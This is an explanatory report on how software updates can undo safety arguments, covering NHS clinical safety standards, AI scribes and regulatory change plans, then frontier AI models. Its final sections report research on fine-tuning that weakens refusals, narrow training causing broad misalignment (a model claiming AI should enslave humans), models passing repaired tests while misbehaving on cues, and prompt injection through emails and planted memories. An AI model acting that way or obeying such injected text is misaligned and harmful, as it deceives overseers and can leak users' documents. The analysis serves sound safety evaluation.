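Many organisations started using scribes before doing this work. Tech Monitor reported that in June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, the NHS's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to technology leaders that non-compliant products were still in widespread clinical use. NHS England told organisations to stop using them. According to SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners, NHS England also reminded organisations to complete a DCB0160 risk assessment before deployment. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* quotes NHS England's warning that liability for non-compliant products would fall on the trust, the practice or even the individual clinician.

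NHS England says its current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI and ambient scribes. It gives this as a reason for reviewing them, along with the shift to developing software in short, continuous cycles. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified important gaps in the standards' scope, including the governance of AI.

### When an update makes a scribe a medical device

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates both medicines and medical devices. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It is a device if the maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or order tests on its own.

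Whether a tool is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the maker's instructions, labelling and advertising. In one of its examples, two AI scribes do the same thing, but only one is a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The MHRA tells makers to check whether the device rules apply "with every change of their product". For our supplier this check would be short, because the new model, like the old one, drafts notes for clinicians to review, so the scribe is still not a device. An occasional invented diagnosis would not change that, because the MHRA doesn't treat unintended outputs as a new purpose in themselves. It expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design or other protective measures before they rely on warnings, so it would presumably prefer the confirmation screen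 to a banner telling doctors to be careful.

The DCB standards are therefore the main safety check on a new language model in an ordinary scribe. A year earlier, device regulation would also have applied, because NHS England's 2025 notice required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least Class 1 device status, the lowest class. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to the MHRA's position and points out that it departs from the earlier NHS rule.

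The official advice is not yet consistent. NHS England published version 3 of its scribing guidance on July 29, 2026, the same day that the regulator, the MHRA, published its own, and revised it to match the MHRA's. But in one passage, NHS England still tells hospitals that a product that summarises with generative AI "likely would qualify as a medical device". A hospital that relied on that passage would reach the opposite conclusion from the MHRA.

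### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device get specified future changes approved before making them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application each time. The FDA finalised its recommendations in December 2024, in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued them in August 2025. They are not binding, but they show what its reviewers expect. A plan has three parts:

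- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* emphasises that the protocol needs acceptance criteria that the maker sets in advance. Under DCB0129, the supplier in the example could look at its test results before deciding whether seven inventions were too many. Under an American plan, it would have set the limit beforehand, and the plan would not have covered the release of a model that exceeded it.

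Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this process. The FDA authorised its plan together with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and final testing sets, so that overlap between the sets could not inflate the test scores. Before release, they also compared the new version with the old one in subgroups of patients to confirm that it was no worse for any subgroup.

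A plan may cover new kinds of input, a retrained model or slight changes in intended use, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). But Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the FDA wants only a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. The maker must use the ordinary rules to decide whether any change outside the plan needs a new application.

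That is a serious limit for a product built on somebody else's language model. The supplier in our example could hardly have described the successor model in its original application, because that model did not yet exist. The supplier could have proposed to accept any model that passed a given set of tests, but that looks more like open-ended permission than a specific modification. A move from outpatient clinics to an emergency department could also be more than a slight change in intended use. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply, and adds that the flexibility American manufacturers get from these plans varies.

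Fibresolve shows that a maker can update a device under a plan, but one case can't show that plans make devices safer. Evidence on generative AI is even scarcer. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by April 2026, and none was generative. In a discussion paper described in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA suggested that makers of generative devices could repeat benchmark tests after a modification. It also asked how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

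Other regulators are moving in the same direction. The EU's AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in its initial one, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. In 2023, the MHRA agreed joint principles for change plans with the FDA and their Canadian counterpart, and *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) discusses the MHRA's proposal to add such plans to the UK's device regulations. However, the MHRA's July 2026 guidance on scribes still applies the 2002 regulations and has makers assess each change as they make it.

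## Do organisations follow these rules in practice?

In most cases, NHS organisations can't show that they follow these rules. The main evidence comes from *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025). Early in 2025, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England: 187 hospital, community and mental health trusts, 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. Public bodies must by law answer such requests unless an exemption applies, and 204 of the 239 had replied by June.

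The request asked each organisation how many health IT systems it used, and how many of them had a safety case report from the maker (under DCB0129), from the organisation itself (under DCB0160), or both. The 178 organisations that said how many systems they had reported 14,747 deployments in total. A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a prescribing system in fifty trusts counts fifty times. This suits DCB0160, which requires every hospital to do its own assessment, but it also means that one maker's missing report can be counted many times.

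Where organisations gave the relevant numbers, 17.3% of deployments had both reports and 70.1% had neither.

### What the percentages mean

| Safety case reports held | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Maker's only (DCB0129) | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only (DCB0160) | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

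Each row has a different total because some organisations did not answer every question. For the same reason, the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

The study also concludes that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance. Organisations reported 5,982 of these. The rest are extrapolated, on the assumption that organisations that gave no compliance figures had about the same share of undocumented systems as those that did. This may understate the total, because an organisation that can't say which of its systems have safety cases probably has safety cases for fewer of them than average.

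The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its systems, compared with 17.3% of systems overall. The median is higher because organisations with many systems tended to have lower rates. For example, if one trust has both reports for 5 of its 10 systems and another has them for 15 of its 190, their rates are 50% and 8%. Those rates average 29%, but only 20 of the 200 systems, or 10%, have both reports.

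The results overstate the share of systems that have reports. Some organisations knew how many of their systems had reports but not how many systems they had. For those organisations, the researchers used the number with reports as the total, so each appeared to have no undocumented systems.

Thirteen organisations said that all their systems had both reports, which Oskrochi and colleagues take as proof that full compliance is achievable. One was a trust with 50 systems, so full compliance isn't limited to organisations with few systems. But eight were integrated care boards, and the median board had just three systems. The other five were trusts, out of 111 that gave compliance figures. Sixteen organisations had no recorded assessment for any system.

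### Which systems need a safety case?

Trusts each reported between 3 and 1,115 systems. Differences in size can't explain a range that wide, so trusts must have disagreed about what to count. One organisation said only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) fell under the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that many organisations undercounted, and that the real compliance gap is probably wider than the one they measured.

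Other organisations may have counted too many products. The request used the standards' definition, which covers any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, with a note that this included clerical products. NHS Digital's later guidance limits the standards to products that influence or support direct care in real time or close to it. A trust's purchasing software, for example, needs a safety case only under the first definition.

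Pavard (2026) complains in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* that organisations often apply the standards to every digital product regardless of risk. Even the narrower wording is open to interpretation, because "near-real-time" means something different to an ambulance crew than to a clinic for long-term conditions. Pavard writes for 8fold Governance, which sells clinical safety services.

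An over-wide definition could explain part of the shortfall at a trust like James Paget University Hospitals, but hardly most of it. The trust's *Freedom of Information Request*, a reply to the same questions, lists 352 systems. Eighteen had both reports, 29 had only the maker's, one had only the trust's own, and 304 had neither. If half of the 352 were clerical products that needed no safety case, and none of the 18 was among them, the share with both reports would rise from 5% to 10%. To reach 50%, the trust would have to rule out all but 36 of its systems.

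### What the study did not check

The study counts documents that organisations said they had. The researchers didn't read them to check whether they were any good or described the version in use. They know of some reports that were barely altered templates, some that were copied from another organisation without being adapted, and some that weren't revised after the system changed, but they don't say how many of each there are. Two of the questions asked for "valid" reports, but the request didn't explain what would make a report valid.

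So the study doesn't show whether organisations keep their safety cases current. A trust that wrote its report in 2019 and has since installed thirty updates without reassessing anything would still count as compliant. The 17.3% is therefore better read as an upper limit than as an estimate of the share of deployments whose documents are complete and up to date.

For makers, Pavard suspects that the figures understate the safety work done, because many may have written DCB0129 reports that hospitals never requested or didn't keep. But hospitals still need the maker's report to find out which controls the maker has left to them.

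The study didn't measure harm either. The researchers had no information about how complex or widely used each system was, so a missing report for an intensive care system counted the same as one for a rarely used program. Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned that 'legacy debt' could pose patient safety risk* (2025) cites a BBC investigation that found 126 instances of serious harm linked to IT problems across 31 trusts, including three deaths. That total doesn't show how many of the systems had a current safety case.

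Two of the study's four authors disclose that they earn money from clinical safety work. Oskrochi is a paid CSO for digital health companies, and Grimes owns Curistica, a consultancy that provides clinical safety services. These interests matter little for the counts, which came from the organisations themselves, but they matter more for the interpretation, such as the claim that introducing generative AI under present conditions is "a recipe for potential disaster". The researchers haven't released their full dataset because they consider it sensitive for the organisations' reputations, but trusts normally publish their own replies.

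### Why compliance is low

Some organisations added comments to their figures. One didn't ask for DCB0129 documents when it bought software because it thought suppliers should provide them by default. Another had no clinical safety process until 2022 and then applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Elsewhere, staff reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when somebody developed the software further. One trust had asked suppliers for documents that didn't exist, and planned to assess those systems when they were next due for an upgrade.

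Oskrochi and colleagues call these answers substandard. They point out that software in use since 2012 has almost certainly had updates, each of which should have prompted a review. This is a good objection, since trusts that assessed every system at its next update would have cleared most of the backlog within a few years. Trusts presumably count only major releases as "upgrades", but the standards cover modifications of every size.

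A follow-up study in the journal *BMJ Innovations* analysed the comments more closely and added figures on staffing. According to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent CSOs, and integrated care boards had 0.4. These numbers come from the 163 organisations that gave working hours, and they probably overstate the time available, because most CSOs do the job alongside another one. At 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director, who is likely to have less time for it than almost anyone else. (The follow-up counts 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, slightly more than the original study.)

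The average trust in the original study had 107 systems. If a full-time CSO works 220 days a year, 1.3 full-time CSOs can give each system less than three days a year. In that time they have to read the supplier's documents, run hazard workshops, assess updates and investigate incidents. James Paget had one full-time CSO for its 352 systems, or less than five hours a year for each. Training takes only 9 to 12 hours, according to Oskrochi and colleagues, and much of it consists of online modules that CSOs work through on their own.

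The follow-up identifies four causes of non-compliance:

- Staff understand the standards poorly.
- Organisations have immature arrangements for governance and oversight.
- Their processes for checking systems don't work well.
- They treat the CSO role as an extra duty for somebody with another job.

The researchers think these problems make each other worse. For example, 37 organisations claimed exemptions from the original request, mostly because of the cost and time of answering. They often explained that they had no central register of systems or couldn't easily get at the data. A part-time CSO may never find the time to build a register, and without one, management can't see how much work is outstanding. A trust also can't reassess a system after a change if it no longer knows it owns the system.

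The evidence for these causes is fairly weak, since it consists of short written comments that the researchers couldn't follow up with questions. But it agrees with what CSOs said in a 2024 survey by the CSO Council, a group within the professional network Digital Health Networks. They complained of too little capacity, colleagues who didn't understand the process, and senior leaders who didn't support the work, according to *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, a sponsored article in Digital Health News.

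Pavard doubts that hiring more CSOs is the answer. Pavard argues that no published evidence shows it improves patient outcomes, and that it takes clinicians away from patients. CSOs across the country also repeat much of each other's work, such as writing down the same training needs and integration requirements for the same product. Oskrochi and colleagues want more CSOs, but they agree about the repetition and propose a central database of makers' reports and a way for trusts to share their own. Sharing would save time on common hazards, but it can't reveal a hazard that comes from one hospital's own settings.

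The researchers collected both CSO hours and safety case counts through their requests. Comparing these across trusts would at least show whether trusts with more CSO time comply better.

### Do safety documents keep up with updates?

HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) gives more direct evidence about updates. HSSIB, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, investigates patient safety problems in England. Several health care organisations told its investigators that they might have received a hazard log and safety case at first, but that a later upgrade might come with only a release note listing the changes.

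A list of changes doesn't show whether the maker thinks the clinical risk has changed. The maker doesn't have to issue a new report if the risk is unchanged, so a hospital that receives no report can't tell without asking whether the maker assessed the upgrade and found no change or didn't assess it.

HSSIB gives no figure for how often this happens, and neither compliance study compared hazard logs with the software in use. An auditor could make this comparison by checking the dates in a hospital's log against the manufacturer's list of releases.

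The way hospitals buy software makes it harder to keep the documents current. A temporary project team usually chooses the prescribing system, and the trust disbands the team once the system is in place. By the third upgrade, the people who knew why the trust relied on a particular control may have left. One CSO told HSSIB that organisations often have no leverage to make a supplier produce its documents after a purchase, and some suppliers won't share them beforehand, citing confidentiality.

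Manufacturers and hospitals also disagree about who is responsible for local settings. Several manufacturers told HSSIB that their responsibility for safety ended once a hospital had configured the system. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve every change to safety-critical software, including changes to its configuration. Configuration matters a great deal in prescribing systems. ePRaSE, a national programme that tests how well these systems catch dangerous prescriptions, found marked differences between trusts using the same manufacturer's product.

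NHS England's digital staff suggested repeating the ePRaSE tests after major upgrades, configuration changes and redesigned workflows. The tests would catch problems that document checks can miss, such as an allergy warning that is switched off but still listed as a control in a hospital's up-to-date hazard log.

Nobody currently enforces the standards. HSSIB found that NHS England receives no information about whether trusts comply and takes no action if they don't. NHS England staff thought that enforcement was the job of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, but the CQC said that it didn't enforce the standards. Its inspectors might confirm that a safety case existed but would be unlikely to assess it, because that takes technical skills. Hospitals' chief pharmacists reported that only some inspectors asked about DCB0160.

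NHS bodies can buy prescribing systems through a national framework that lists 21 manufacturers, all of which have declared that they meet DCB0129. The organisation that runs the framework doesn't check these declarations, but HSSIB found that people assumed a listed product was good or safe.

Requirement 7.2.2 obliges organisations to reconsider the safety case when they receive an incident report, so these reports could in theory expose an outdated case. But HSSIB searched the national reporting system and found only 127 reports that specifically attributed an incident to electronic prescribing, and many were too vague to show what the software had done.

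Warnings can also take years to reach organisations. In 2019 a hospital pharmacist reported that prescribing systems were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug with a similar name. Alphabetical menus make the two easy to confuse. NHS England issued a national alert in 2025, after some patients with penicillin allergies had received penicillin-based antibiotics and at least one had reportedly died. The 2019 report was a reason for hospitals to revisit their hazard logs, but most probably never heard of it.

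HSSIB recommends that NHS England or the health department set up external checks, and that the CQC's new inspection frameworks cover "ongoing compliance" with DCB0160 for prescribing systems. HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, asked the CQC to consider something similar in 2022, but the CQC has since abandoned the single inspection framework it was planning. HSSIB also reviewed 63 of its investigation reports and found that risks from patient record systems were "persistent despite national recommendations", according to the Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns*.

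### Are older systems safer?

Many undocumented systems are old. CSOs use the term "legacy debt" for the backlog of software that hospitals have used for years without ever completing the safety work. In an October 2024 advisory statement quoted by Oskrochi and colleagues, the CSO Council argued that if such a system has run without problems for many years, "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower".

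Ben Jeeves, then the council's chair, told Digital Health News that complete compliance was probably unachievable in many cases. He suggested that organisations give each old system a risk score and write safety cases for the ones that stand out. Pavard goes further and argues that staff already know and manage most of the risks of long-established systems, so writing a safety case for one now would often be a bureaucratic exercise, especially if the hospital plans to replace the system soon.

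A long record of safe use is evidence of safety, and people who have worked with a program for ten years know many of its faults. Trusts also have so few CSOs that documenting a stable appointments system takes time away from work on a new prescribing system. But a good record covers only the ways people have used the system so far, and only the kinds of failure they would have noticed.

A case in HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children* (2022) shows the first limit. A hospital trust introduced electronic prescribing on a children's heart ward after using it on adult wards for just over seven years. Ten months later, a doctor there meant to prescribe 1,500 units of a blood thinner for a four-year-old girl. The doctor picked the drug from a list for adults, which filled in an adult dose of 15,000 units, and didn't correct the dose. The girl received ten times the intended dose on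 five occasions over a weekend, and a scan then showed a new bleed in her brain.

The years of use on adult wards had provided no evidence about this hazard, because the adult dose was a sensible default there. A software manufacturer told HSIB that it would expect a trust using adult settings for children to include the risk in its safety case. HSIB found no evidence that the trust had done so. Whether a doctor might pick the adult dose is an obvious question to ask about a children's ward, so a proper reassessment before the move would have had a good chance of catching the problem, though the trust would still have had to act on what it found.

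QRISK2 shows the second limit. This calculator estimated a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which helped GPs decide whom to offer statins. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, patient record software from the supplier TPP produced wrong scores from 2009 until 2016 because it matched the codes in patients' records to the calculator's inputs incorrectly. The fault affected between 260,000 and 270,000 people. Such errors are hard to notice. If the software fails to recognise a code for diabetes, for example, the calculator treats the patient as not having diabetes and returns a score that is too low but looks normal.

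Seven years of apparently trouble-free use would have looked like evidence that the calculator was safe. This seriously weakens the council's argument, at least for software whose calculations users can't see. Nothing on the screen showed GPs this risk, so they couldn't have known about it and managed it in the way Pavard supposes staff generally do.

Keeping the safety case current would probably not have been enough to catch the fault. The duty to reassess applies when something changes, and this fault had been there since 2009. A maker could have carefully analysed every later modification without examining the faulty matching, because nobody had modified it. No incident would have prompted a review either, as long as nobody knew that the scores were wrong. A general practice's own DCB0160 assessment would have been even less likely to catch the fault, because the practice could see the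 score but not how the software produced it.

The maker could have caught the fault by entering invented patients whose correct scores it already knew and comparing the results. A good safety case would have made this test more likely by listing wrongly matched codes as a hazard and the test as a control. If the hazard wasn't listed, the maker could have kept a poor safety case current by revising it every year and still missed the fault.

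Oskrochi and colleagues use QRISK2 to argue that missing safety cases should cause serious concern. The example shows that a serious fault can go unnoticed in old software, but not that better paperwork would have revealed it. They also cite the national breast screening system, where incompatible systems and a failed backup affected 122,000 women between 2009 and 2018, and the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is unrelated to health care. They chose these examples because the systems failed badly, so the examples can't show how common such faults are.

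Jeeves has since described the problem in stronger terms. In *How yesterday's systems are causing today's clinical safety issues*, Dawson, Jeeves and Mullen write that old systems pose increasing risks as they become obsolete and suppliers stop supporting them. Many organisations don't have a list of their old systems, and sometimes only one person or a small group understands how a system works, which undermines the claim that staff know the risks.

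The proposal to start with the riskiest systems is still sensible, given how few CSOs there are. But the QRISK2 case suggests that the scoring should take account of whether anyone would notice an error. A program that calculates doses or decides where to send referrals in the background deserves attention before one that just crashes a lot, even if staff complain much more about the crashes.

### The review of the standards

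The focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 supported keeping the standards mandatory and concluded that no existing alternative could replace them. They said the current ways of securing compliance were not enough, and asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and a link to hospital inspections. They also wanted requirements to vary with risk, as those for medical devices do. That would partly answer Pavard's objection, because a low-risk clerical product would need less work.

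The 2026 consultation covers all of these subjects, but in different sections of its questionnaire. NHS England says changes to the specifications, which contain the requirements, will probably come from the second section. That section asks whether the standards should accommodate agile development, whether they cover every phase of a product's life and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. The questions about old systems, AI and compliance are in the third section, which is optional and deals with guidance and wider support.

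The question about AI is only whether the "implementation guidance" should extend to AI-enabled technology. The guidance isn't binding, so extending it would not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. People who want a binding rule about AI can still propose one in the second section, which is open to suggestions for new requirements.

The questionnaire contains no suggestions for how the standards might accommodate agile development, with its small, frequent releases. Under the existing rules, a CSO must approve every version of the hazard log, so a supplier that changes its product several times a week needs a CSO who is almost always available. Without one, the supplier will be tempted to decide that most of its changes don't affect the log.

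NHS England offers four options for old systems: treat them like new systems but allow more time to comply, use a risk-based approach to decide which standards apply, follow a separate set of requirements, or rely on a record of safe use ("proven in-use") to reduce the requirements. The last option would make the CSO Council's argument a rule. Given what happened with QRISK2, it would be wise to accept a record of safe use only if somebody had also tested for errors that users wouldn't notice.

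NHS England's questions about compliance are milder than what the focus groups wanted. It asks what support would help organisations, how to encourage compliance and how oversight might improve "over time". It has promised a report summarising the responses and setting out its proposed revisions to the standards.

According to HSSIB, the notices that give the current standards their legal status will stop being valid after July 2027, and in spring 2026 NHS England was still deciding which standards would get new notices. Trusts and makers that didn't comply with a new notice could face penalties, but HSSIB couldn't get a clear answer about how compliance would be monitored.

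## Which changes to a frontier AI system can undo its safety argument?

Almost any change to a frontier AI system can undo its safety argument, but different changes affect different premises. A claim that the model can't do something may no longer hold if the model gets more time or different tools than it had in testing, and a change to its weights or instructions can undermine a claim that it refuses harmful requests.

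| Change | Premise it can falsify |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer or a customer | The model still refuses harmful requests and behaves as it did in tests |
| New tools, memory or scaffolds | The model can't do the harm, and its mistakes stay inside the conversation |
| More computing per answer | The testers saw the best the model can do |
| New system prompt or safeguards | The model runs under the same instructions and protections as in the tests |
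| New users or uses, including internal ones | The people and oversight around the model are the ones the developer assumed |
| Publishing the weights | The developer can watch how people use the model, fix it and withdraw it |

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Researchers reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They took the position of a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, and made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models. Two of the five training sets contained general instructions with answers, and the others contained coding requests, maths word problems and medical questions. They then gave each version 288 harmful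 requests and used a separate model to judge whether the version had complied.

In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After light fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding requests, it complied with between 34% and 59%. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, raised that to between 54% and 84%. But after light fine-tuning on the maths or medical data, the model never complied with more than 1.4%.

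A description of the training data is a poor substitute for testing the resulting model, even when the data is mathematical or medical. For the seven models that made up most of the experiment, 39 of the 42 versions trained on such data stayed within a few points of the original model's compliance rate. The other three were versions of OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after maths training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that standard fine-tuning on the same maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, which had held up well in tests by Cao and colleagues. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests may explain the conflict. Even repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points.

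Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. When it read the state at the end of the request, it separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the internal state for harmful requests had shifted towards the state for harmless ones. The models still represented the harm but refused less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also attributes the weakness to the mechanism that produces refusals, and argues that this explains why refusals are both fragile and recoverable. A developer that used a model's internal recognition of harm as evidence of safety could therefore find that evidence still strong after the model had begun complying with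 most harmful requests.

Systems that accept speech have the same problem. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised compliance with harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. The 87% figure is the worst result across three models, and the researchers selected the recordings rather than using a typical customer's data.

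### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that it didn't disclose. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Models trained on secure code didn't show this effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment.

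The 20% figure comes from a small set of questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. That is still a large change for a model that had learned only to write bad code.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer that reran only its refusal tests after such an update would probably find nothing wrong. Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to cause the opposite failure: the model stays polite but complies with requests it should refuse. A developer therefore needs to test for both.

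Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was less common than early results suggested. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and tested them with 240 prompts. Only two models became more misaligned under both seeds than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long.

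Betley and colleagues are more pessimistic about early stopping. They followed a 32-billion-parameter model through its training and concluded that the coding skill and the misbehaviour were too closely entwined for early stopping to separate them. The two teams studied models of very different sizes, which may account for some of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence for early stopping is encouraging but incomplete, because one of their early-stopped models behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. The two models that misbehaved consistently each had more than 200 billion parameters, which makes them the kind most relevant here.

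A developer might try to repair a model by adding good training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22% when the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also produced models that could pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contained cues from coding. The setup was small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows that a repair can improve test results without fixing the underlying problem.

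Inspecting the training data isn't a reliable precaution either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned, although a person reading the data would have seen only numbers.

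### Why a claim that a model "cannot" depends on the setup

New tools and scaffolds can change what an AI system is able to do without changing the model's weights. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attack. The attack will succeed about 35% of the time. If a scaffold checks each step and lets the model retry once, and the retries are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack about 90% of the time. A safety claim that relied on the attack usually failing would then be false, even if the test done without the scaffold was accurate.

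Using more computing per answer can have a similar effect. A model that solves an exercise in 2% of attempts looks incapable if testers let it try only once or twice. With 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving the exercise at least once. Repeated attempts work best when success is easy to recognise, as in the capture-the-flag exercises described earlier, where the solver either finds the hidden string or doesn't. A model can also use extra computing to reason for longer before it answers.

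Falling computing costs weaken the safety argument further. If testers stopped at $50 per attempt because few attackers would pay more, the result is less reassuring once $5 buys the same computing. A claim that a model can't do a task therefore means that it failed with the tools, scaffold and budget the testers used. Testers can allow some margin by using a stronger setup than customers will have, but they have to guess how quickly scaffolds will improve.

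A new model version can invalidate a safety argument that relies on the model being unable to do something. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An argument that an earlier model was too weak for such attacks could therefore not apply to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing once it determined that the model might reach the threshold.

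The setup also affects how easily outsiders can manipulate a model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks delivered through chat, but failed more often against attacks that came through tools and outside content. A safety case that cited the chat figure for an agent with a browser would understate the risk.

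### What changed when a model got an email account

Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. They run on the existing GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. The launch changed what the model could access and how long it could work unattended.

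OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent, called a dot, that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A chatbot that misread the policy would give the user a wrong answer, but an agent that misread it could send the shop a false claim in the user's name.

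OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists such hazards for an earlier agent that used a browser, including prompt injection, mistakes that are hard to reverse, and users who ask the agent to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI drew on its existing safety work for the underlying GPT-4o model and added controls for the new risks, such as requiring confirmation before critical actions. Reusing the old evidence was sensible, since some of it still applies when the model is given a browser. But tests of conversation are a poor guide to how the model will treat a malicious web page.

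OpenAI gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into forwarding the user's tax documents to an attacker. This works only if the agent reads messages from strangers, can open private documents and can send email. A user who connects a mailbox may grant all of that access in one step. Even a rare failure matters when many people use the same agent. If a malicious email worked 0.05% of the time, an attacker who sent it to a million agents would succeed about 500 times.

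Memory can make such an attack last longer. If an agent stores its user's preferences, a malicious page could plant a false one that influences tasks weeks later. A tester who starts every exercise with an empty memory would miss this.

This access is still growing. In December 2026, *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that dots could now sign in to websites using stored passwords. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the US a feature called Wallet, which completes purchases with the user's approval. Requiring approval helps control risk if people read what they approve. In the scribe example, doctors stopped reading a confirmation screen that appeared too often, and someone who gets twenty requests a day from a dot might do the same.

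### Changes to instructions, safeguards and surroundings

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Developers can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and businesses that build on a model often write their own. Even a harmless-looking instruction can matter. In the experiment with Python strings, a request that concerned only the format of the answer exposed misbehaviour that the standard questions had missed. Good behaviour under one system prompt is therefore incomplete evidence about behaviour under another, although that model had unusual training and the result doesn't mean that most formatting instructions are dangerous.

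Safeguards outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, support a different part of the argument. If a developer argues that a filter blocks dangerous answers, loosening the filter to reduce complaints about false alarms weakens the case even though the model hasn't changed. Strengthening the filter could make the case more cautious than necessary but also create new problems, such as blocking legitimate medical questions.

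The way people use a system can change without any decision by the developer. In May 2025, OpenAI said it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. An overly agreeable answer about a holiday plan may do little harm, but one about whether to stop taking medication can be dangerous. A test of general helpfulness might give both answers the same score.

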